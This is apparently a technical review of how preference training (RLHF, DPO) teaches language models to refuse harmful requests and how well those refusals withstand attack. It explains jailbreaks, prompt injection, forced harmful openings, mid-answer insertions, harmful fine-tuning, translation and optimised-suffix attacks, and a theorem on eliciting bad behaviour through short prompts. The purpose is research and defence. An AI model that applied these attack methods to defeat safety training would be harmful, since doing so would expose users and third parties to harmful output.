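# Preference-based training of language models: resistance to jailbreaks and agentic attacks, and compute cost

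## Preference training, jailbreaks and attacks on agents

Preference-based training is a family of methods for changing how a large language model behaves after its initial training on text. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better (the chosen answer) and one as worse (the rejected answer), and trains the model to favour answers like the chosen ones. Developers use these methods to make assistants more helpful, more concise or better at following instructions, and to teach them to refuse harmful requests. To teach refusal, they use pairs in which the chosen answer declines a harmful request and the rejected answer complies.

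Some users look for inputs, called jailbreaks, that get a model to give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse. The problem has grown since developers began connecting models to browsers, mailboxes and code. A model that acts through such tools, called an agent, can do harmful things as well as describe them, and it reads text written by strangers as it works. How far preference training protects against these risks depends on the training objective and the preference pairs used.

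### From predicting text to refusing

Pretraining teaches a language model to assign probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the preceding text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that this objective favours statistical likelihood over factual correctness or safety. If the training text contains answers to dangerous questions, the model will produce such answers.

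The usual first correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer gathers prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers token by token. To get refusals, the developer includes harmful requests with a refusal as the answer to imitate. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the loss as a weighted sum:

L = α · (loss on refusals of harmful prompts) + (1 − α) · (loss on normal answers to harmless prompts)

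The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer, so it shrinks as the model learns to imitate that answer. A larger weight α, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the model safer but may make it less useful, most visibly through over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, a model that associates the word "kill" too strongly with refusing will turn away a programmer who wants to kill a process.

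Imitation has a gap, though. It presents good answers and never marks a bad one as bad. Preference training fills that gap with comparisons.

### RLHF, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a model of human preferences, then trains the language model to produce outputs that the preference model scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models, and later work followed their approach. The team hired about 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts.

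Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each one yielded between 6 and 36 preference pairs. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the label depended on who gave it in more than a quarter of comparisons.

From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

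P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To fit the model, one minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

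Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups to test how well reward models predicted their choices. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. These rates are close to the rate at which people agreed with each other, but the prediction for any single pair is still far from certain.

In the last step the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. They did not let it chase the score freely. The quantity to maximise, on average over prompts x and the model's own answers y, is

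r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the model in training (the "policy") and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β is the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty is there. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy could drift to text where the scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

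Whether this procedure teaches a model to refuse depends on the preference labels. For potentially harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, and asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The most influential early example of RLHF was therefore not mainly refusal training.

### Labels from models instead of people

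Human labels for harmful content are slow to collect and can reward the wrong behavior. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Constitutional AI* that crowdworkers in their earlier work had rewarded evasive answers to harmful inputs, and that the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation.

Their alternative starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It answers harmful prompts, criticises its own answers against a written principle and revises them, and the researchers then use the revisions for SFT. For the preference stage, a model sees a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the better answer. These choices replace human labels for harmlessness, but the researchers still use human labels for helpfulness. The method needed only about ten principles where earlier training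 had used tens of thousands of human labels, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to ones trained on human harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues also warned that automating the judgement may make it harder to see how decisions are made.

Preference labels from AI models are now common. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 125,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4.1 and another 125,000 built with a heuristic. Any mistakes the judge model makes about harm carry over into the pairs it labels.

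### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a reward model and fresh answers from the policy throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), developed by Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither, and training takes less compute. It starts from the same objective as RLHF and solves it analytically.

Divide the objective by −β, so that maximising becomes minimising. The task is now to make the average of

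log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β

as small as possible. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which gives the log of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all answers Z(x) and divide by it:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π_opt, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the divergence matters. It reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy is π_opt, which is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by exp(reward/β).

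To see the effect of β, suppose the reference model refuses a request 10% of the time and complies otherwise, and refusing earns one more point of reward than complying. At the optimum, β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of refusing by e² ≈ 7.4, so the model refuses about 45% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the model complies about once in 2,450 times.

The formula is no direct help in training, because Z(x) runs over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But one can turn the formula around and read off the reward from the policy:

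r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, both answers share the same prompt, and so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is the probability of a human preference in terms of two language models. Replace π_opt with the model in training, take the negative logarithm, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

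L = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ) )

Suppose the chosen answer to a harmful request is a refusal, and partway through training the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is +2 for the refusal and −3 for the harmful answer. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the refusal, and about a twentieth as likely to give the harmful answer. With β = 0.1, the margin inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, the loss is −ln σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47.

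At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In this example, the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of e⁵, about 150, but the loss has fallen by only a third. The two log-ratios would have to differ by about 30 to bring the loss below 0.05. The margin also affects the size of each update, because the gradient is multiplied by a weight of σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 in this example, and close to zero once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin.

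A low loss in preference training is limited evidence of how a model will behave, because it reflects the probabilities of two particular texts, whereas a user receives newly sampled text. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three unsuccessful attempts to use DPO to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. One attempt used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses, with β = 0.1, and reached near-perfect training metrics, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The test was small, but the result is clear, and the paper plausibly attributes it to the small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply.

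Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as PPO-based RLHF. They did not test refusal under attack.

### The modern order of stages

Many developers now add a further stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RLVR as replacing the learned reward model of RLHF with a fixed rule-based checker, while the trial-and-error training stays the same. The checker might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. RLVR uses no preference pairs and is mainly meant to improve skills whose results a program can check.

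Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the full sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, and they released the checkpoint from each stage, so outsiders can see where the refusals come from. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on harmful requests from two benchmarks, in most cases with no jailbreak beyond the benchmark's own wording. They took one response per request and had another model judge whether the final answer gave substantive harmful help. Unlike the "Instruct" branch, the "Think" branch writes out its reasoning before answering.

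| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after final RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after final RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced nearly all of the reduction in the unsafe rate. DPO raised the rate in both branches, and the later reinforcement learning did not bring either one down to the level of the Instruct model after SFT. These results do not show that DPO cannot teach refusal, because Olmo 3's pairs cover chat, mathematics and precise instruction following as well as safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 150,000 pairs in all (a lower total than the counts above imply), of which 2,203 came from one safety source, CoCoNot. Training mostly on pairs about other things may well cause a model to lose some of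 its refusals.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also supports that reading. It measures how many refusals models lose between SFT and DPO when the preference pairs come from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Models that had seen safety text at the end of pretraining refused no more than others after SFT, but they kept more of their refusals through DPO. So the same preference training can erode refusals by different amounts in models that looked alike beforehand.

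### A recipe for safety pairs

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of obtaining refusals for DPO training, using a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters at the Chinese video company Bilibili. Both methods use the SFT model's ordinary answer to an unsafe request as the rejected answer. The first takes the chosen answer from a collection of refusals written by people. The second uses a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the SFT model to refuse, and takes that refusal as the chosen answer.

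They adopted the self-written refusals. The human-written ones had high perplexity under the SFT model, meaning that the model assigned them low probability. Training the model towards them made it refuse more often in general and lose other abilities. A refusal in the model's own words requires a smaller change to the model, and more of that change can affect whether the model refuses rather than how it phrases the refusal.

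The safety pairs were part of a set of over 100,000 pairs that also covered writing and instruction following. Training ran for one epoch with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. The report came out in July 2026, but its comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, so the recipe may be older. On Li and colleagues' own benchmark of more than 300 prompts, which covers areas such as knowledge, writing and reasoning, DPO raised the average score from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3. They give no figures for refusals, over-refusals or jailbreaks, so the case for self-written refusals rests on a sensible mechanism and their own account.

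*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds preference pairs from the model's own answers, so both sides of a pair are in the model's own style. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, and the prompt yields a pair if the answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer. The paper also adds short harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in form. Without them, nearly every short request in the safety data would come with a refusal, and the model could learn to refuse short requests.

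### Who attacks, and what they control

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For language models, the most useful division is by who the attacker is.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes the prompt, can rephrase it as often as the service allows, and wants harmful text back. Through a chat window the user sees only the model's answers, but a user who has downloaded the weights can also compute gradients to search for effective inputs, or change how the model samples its answers. Safety pairs fit this threat most closely because their prompts are the requests such a user makes, stated openly.

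A user can also give an agent a harmful task. The attacker and the prompt are the same as in a jailbreak, but the harm comes from actions such as sending messages or running code, often over many steps that each look harmless. A written refusal doesn't prevent the harm if the agent still makes the tool calls. Ordinary preference pairs consist of two written answers, so it is an open empirical question whether training on them also teaches a model to refuse harmful actions.

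In a prompt injection attack, unlike in a jailbreak, the user is honest, and a third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output that the agent will read. The agent should ignore the planted text and finish the user's legitimate task rather than refuse it. The planted instructions may not look harmful. "Forward this file", for example, would be a legitimate instruction if it came from the user. A model that refuses every harmful request could therefore still fall for prompt injection, because resisting it requires identifying where an instruction came from.

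According to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy used "prompt injection" for both kinds of attack, calling it "direct" when the user attempted it and "indirect" when a third party planted it. Using "jailbreak" for attacks by users and "prompt injection" for attacks by third parties avoids confusing the two, which have different victims.

### What an attack success rate measures

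The attack success rate (ASR) is the common measure for all three threats. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition as the share of harmful requests for which a judge J counts at least one of up to K responses as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts goals that the attacker reached, and a goal may have taken one attempt or hundreds. Both J and K can change the rate drastically.

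Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests each. One attack, based on translation, needs only ordinary chat access and four responses per request. By keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, it worked in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model that scored the same attack for specific and convincing harmful content counted 4 successes, or 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected responses just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

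No judge was consistently stricter. Another attack had a success rate of 0% according to a fine-tuned classifier and 37.3% according to the scoring model. Without human labels for the same responses, nobody can tell which judge was wrong.

The number of attempts matters as much, and much of the success credited to clever attacks may come from simply trying many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31, and found that the first was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and the second on a single response. They also put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very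 random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 0.88 on that model, with a different judge.

The right attack budget depends on the threat. A patient user with a chat account can try a hundred times, while an injected instruction on a web page may be read only once. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many published evaluations run each attack with its original search settings, so budgets differ between attacks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that the system prompt and the chat template (the formatting around a conversation) also change the attack success rate.

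Comparisons that use a fixed judge and a fixed budget can still mislead if the judge errs differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed half the time and a judge is 80% accurate. On the first system, the judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.60. On the second, it correctly identifies 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the measured rate is 0.46 and the second system looks safer even though both are equally vulnerable. Some requests in the test sets are also doubtful. One study classified ten prompts as prohibited political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering them would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case.

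A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Bai and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which would be harmless but useless. A low attack success rate is therefore informative only when reported with the same model's over-refusal rate, measured in the same configuration on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

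## What the mathematics of preference training implies for refusals

A model can rank a safety pair correctly and still comply with the request, as happened in the failed attempts on the small Portuguese model. The DPO formula partly explains why.

### The DPO gradient

Write m for the margin in the DPO loss, which is β times the gap between the two log-ratios. Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which one training step moves the model:

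step ∝ β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) )

The bracketed term pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and β · σ(−m) scales both pushes. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 50, m is 5 and σ(−m) is about 0.007, down from 0.5 at the start of training, so the pair has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence.

Moderate changes to each token can produce a gap of 50, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. Suppose the harmful answer has 100 tokens and training cuts the probability of each by 40%. The log-probability of the whole answer falls by 51, and the pair then has almost no further effect on training. This can happen without the refusal becoming any more likely, and the first token of the harmful answer still has 60% of its old probability.

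Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue from this gradient that DPO is poorly suited to training refusals. They simplify by treating each whole answer as a single option that the model picks from a list. The gradient weight for SFT on the refusal is then one minus the refusal's probability, so it is still 0.4 when the model refuses 60% of the time. DPO's weight depends only on the gap. If the other 40% of the probability is on answers that appear in no training pair, the gap can be 50 and the weight 0.007 while the model still fails to refuse 40% of the time. That failure rate might be acceptable for a preference about tone, but a user who can retry a harmful request needs the model to fail only once.

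They also worry about those unlisted answers. An update that favours one refusal over one harmful text can also raise the probability of a third text, and the loss does not penalise this. In their experiments, DPO made refusal tokens less likely after a harmful opening than they were in the original model. However, they trained for ten epochs, while the Bilibili recipe used one, and the longer training may exaggerate the effect.

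The fading weight slows training but never stops it. If every label favours refusal, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a developer could in principle keep training. The effect of this extra training on the refusal itself is less certain, because the loss doesn't depend on how likely the refusal is by itself.

### How a preferred refusal can become less likely

The DPO loss is the same when the chosen and rejected answers have log-ratios of +25 and −25 as when they have log-ratios of −10 and −60. In the second case, both answers have become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to other text.

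A short calculation shows when this happens. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step, the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

and it falls whenever the overlap g_c · g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖². Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 3 and their overlap is 1.5. The chosen answer then changes by −0.5 units and the rejected one by −7.5, so the gap widens by 7 and the loss improves. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling "gradient entanglement" and trace it to losses that specify only the difference between two answers.

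Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that preference training can make the preferred answer much less likely, even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. "No" and "Never" have similar internal vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

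The same thing happened with refusals. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the loss to pairs whose two answers looked alike to the model, using a score of the same form as the expression above:

score = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected answer. The derivation treats those vectors as free parameters, which they aren't in a real network, but the score worked in practice. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the collapse, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. On this account, a pair of refusals that differ slightly in tone is probably riskier than a refusal paired with plain compliance.

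Preference labels are also relative. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that opens with a token refusal and then supplies the malicious instructions. That answer might well be preferred to one that supplies them immediately, but it would still be unsafe. RLHF shares this weakness to the extent that its reward model learns from such comparisons. But its last stage maximises the average score of answers that the model generates, so its objective, unlike DPO's, depends on where the lost probability goes.

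### Shallow alignment

Real safety training seems to concentrate the change at the start of the answer, rather than spreading it evenly as in the 100-token example. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and later work has mostly treated it as the normal case.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested pretrained models with no safety training by forcing each answer to open with a short refusal phrase. On 330 harmful instructions, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A pretrained model can already complete a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing how answers open.

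Qi and colleagues compared pretrained models with their safety-trained versions, token by token, along harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. An attacker who can set the opening of the answer therefore bypasses most of what safety training changed. An attacker can do this by running downloaded weights or using a service that lets the caller begin the model's reply. As the number of forced tokens grew, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps.

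The explanation covers both SFT and RLHF. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so SFT data contain no examples of recovering from a harmful opening. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the RLHF half of this into a theorem. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is then the average, over the preceding text, of

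Cov( h_t , ∇log π(token t) )

If the first word settles whether the answer will be harmful, h_t no longer depends on later words, so the covariance at those positions is zero and they contribute nothing. More data or longer training with the same objective would not change that. Where harm is only mostly settled, the contribution is small but not zero, and Young bounds it by the square root of the variance in expected harm that the token accounts for.

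The fact that a position contributes nothing to the gradient does not by itself imply that the model's behaviour there stays the same. Young's analysis of the trained model gives each position its own parameters, but in a real network all positions share the same weights, so an update prompted by the first word can alter the tenth. The theorem also concerns answers sampled from the model, whereas DPO trains on fixed texts and its gradient includes every token of both answers.

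Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a proof that does cover SFT and DPO. They assume that after some number of tokens, the base model gives each next token a probability near 1, above 1 − ε. The gradient from such a token is at most a constant times √(2ε), so late tokens hardly affect training. The proof also requires a learning rate low enough to limit how far the weights can move in total.

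Lyu and colleagues checked how well real models meet the main assumption by measuring the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assign to the next token of harmful answers and refusals. These probabilities rise sharply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues consider even values around 0.5 high for ordinary prose. At ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound guarantees no reduction. They say the measurements support a soft version of the assumption. The theorem therefore provides a plausible cause but doesn't show how strong it is in an actual model.

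Their experiments are better evidence that the weakness extends beyond the opening of a response. An attacker who controls the model's output can insert a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal, and the model tends to continue it. With passages of 25 to 100 tokens, this attack succeeded 77% to 86% of the time against a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that had received further ordinary refusal training. Training the model to recover from harmful openings cut the success rate of forced openings to between 4% and 21%, but the mid-answer attack still worked 18% to 34% of the time. Training on mid-answer passages reduced the mid-answer attack's success rate to between 3% and 6%, so models evidently can learn to recover if their training data include examples of harmful text followed by a recovery.

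Young's proposed remedy penalizes the model during training whenever, given a harmful passage to continue, it fails to produce a word that begins a refusal. At the optimum, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of this recovery. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises this to 60%. The guarantee covers only the word that starts the recovery, and only the kinds of harmful passage included in training.

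Shallowness thus results from common objectives and data, and not all training has to produce it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before deciding. Its divergence from an unaligned counterpart is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first tokens. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared SFT, SFT with written reasoning and the preference method ORPO on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The training method changed how the models computed refusals internally. No method produced refusals that were spread over many components, left general ability intact and could still be corrected with small edits.

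### Do models know why they refuse?

A model's refusal could be shallow even if the model has worked out, before it starts writing, that the request is dangerous. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals depend on reasoning by damaging the reasoning and checking whether the refusals changed.

Hu and colleagues chose which parts of the model to damage by fitting a simple classifier to the output of every attention head, a small unit that moves information between positions in the text. One set of classifiers separated harmful prompts from ordinary questions almost perfectly from the earliest layers on. Another set, trained to tell correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions, did no better than chance in the first 11 layers and passed 60% accuracy only in later ones. They then took the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers that scored best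 on the common-sense task and disabled them by setting their weights to zero.

| Model | Common-sense accuracy, before → after | Safe answers to harmful prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

Accuracy fell by about a third or more, but safety hardly changed. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models reject harmful prompts without understanding why they are harmful, which would explain why disguised requests succeed.

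The result supports quite well the narrower claim that refusing an openly harmful request does not require whatever these heads do for common-sense questions. The prompts were undisguised harmful requests from standard collections, and a model can probably recognise many of them from their vocabulary alone. Common-sense quizzes are also only a rough proxy for the reasoning needed to detect a disguised request. The choice of heads is a weak point, because in layers where classifiers perform at chance, the "best" heads may rank highest partly by luck. Disabling an equal number of random heads would show how much the selection matters.

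The safety score is also unreliable, because a separate model judged whether each answer was safe, and a damaged model that writes nonsense or refuses everything would pass. The classifiers could still separate harmful from ordinary prompts after the damage, which offers some reassurance. This shows that the information is present, but not that it affects whether the model refuses. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence across this body of work is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models, but does not establish that training after pretraining changes only style.

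### Why harmful answers keep some probability

The closed-form optimum of preference training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a positive number, so any answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. Actual training falls short of this optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average reward available at each KL divergence from the starting model, and found PPO and DPO well below it on a safety task and a summarisation task. Imperfect training can't reduce an answer's probability to zero either, because a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability whatever the training method.

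A harmful answer's probability can be positive but negligible. At β = 0.1, scoring 5 points below a refusal cuts an answer's odds against that refusal by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Lowering β further can make harmful answers even rarer, but the same exponential also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from these mistakes grows exponentially with their size and with 1/β.

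### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

If a model has only a tiny probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, a user who asks once is unlikely to see it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024, first posted in April 2023) argues that this low probability does not protect against a user who chooses the prompt. According to its abstract, for any behaviour with a finite probability there exist prompts that bring it out, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. The theorem itself requires three assumptions.

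The model must be a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight w, and a well-behaved one. The bad component has to stay bad on average after every possible prompt. And the two must be distinguishable, which means that each further sentence written by the bad component favours it over the good one by at least d on average, measured as a KL divergence. Given a scale on which −1 is the worst behaviour, a prompt of

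( ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ) / d

sentences then brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad component's guaranteed level.

The attack works by Bayesian updating. Each sentence of the prompt is written in the style of the bad component and adds about d to the log-odds that the text comes from that component. Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/w) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20 for Llama models. With the values least favourable to the attacker, w is about 10⁻¹³, and seven sentences are enough for ε = 0.1. If the bad component were another million times rarer, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

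Several defences force an attacker to use a longer prompt but don't make the attack impossible. A protective system prompt raises the required length in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, and the user must outweigh them. Sampling n answers and keeping the best one adds only ln(n)/d sentences, which is less than one sentence for n = 100 and d = 5.

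The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the bad component stays bad. A model that ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence one time in a thousand has a finite probability of harmful behaviour, but no prompt can make that behaviour more common. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no part of it is persistently harmful, so the abstract's "any behaviour" is too broad. A model that can begin a harmful answer and then return to harmless text also breaks the assumption, in a more useful way.

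Real models seem to come close to meeting this condition. The forced openings of Qi and colleagues and the mid-answer passages of Lyu and colleagues both show models continuing in the same vein as the text so far. Wolf and colleagues also tested the prediction directly on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly, then prompted the chat model with text sampled from that copy. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated over roughly three sentences, close to the length calculated from their fitted values.

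That test used stand-ins for a model's true components, because nobody knows how to extract the real ones, if they exist. It measured disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can express in a single sentence. Dangerous technical help requires a long, correct answer, and a prompt that brings out a hostile persona doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. The estimates of w and d come from one older model family and could be quite different for a current model with recovery training.

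A limit on prompt length would have to be severe to matter, because the attack prompts can be just a few sentences long. The attacker also needs a source of suitable text, but the experiment suggests that a fine-tuned open model can supply it, at least when that model is a copy of the target. The theorem assumes that the prompt reaches the model and the answer reaches the user. A system-level classifier, meaning a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, can block either one, but the proof doesn't cover how reliably it would do so.

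Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer (lower w) but easier to single out with a prompt (higher d). In their measurements, d was about five times larger for the RLHF-trained model than for the pretrained one. If d rises fivefold, ln(1/w) must also rise about fivefold to keep the required prompt as long as before. They leave the conjecture open, and their measurements cover only two behaviours in one model family, which is too little to settle it.

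## Experiments comparing training methods under jailbreak attack

Theory gives reasons to doubt that refusals taught by preference training will hold up under attack, but several of them also apply to imitation, so experiments are needed to compare the two methods. The results conflict: some preference-trained models withstand attacks that quickly break models trained by imitation, while other models become easier to break after DPO. Differences in the safety data, and in the stage of training at which they were used, seem to explain more of this conflict than the choice of training method does.

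### Optimised suffixes on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, attacked 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Developers had used RLHF or DPO for safety training on six of the models, two each from the Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Starling families.

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), requires a model's weights. It searches for a suffix, a short and usually meaningless string that makes the model comply when a user adds it to a harmful request. Each search could run for up to 24 hours and looked for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests. The average search took about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in the work that introduced the attack. An attacker without the target's weights can run the search on another model and hope the suffix also works on the target.

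Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers. Meade and colleagues reported how many percentage points a suffix added to the attack success rate, counting any decrease as zero. Suffixes found on the imitation-trained models Vicuna and Guanaco barely raised the rate on the six preference-trained models. Two other search methods gave similar results. Even searches run directly on a preference-trained model often failed. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the average rise was 4 points, and two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers.

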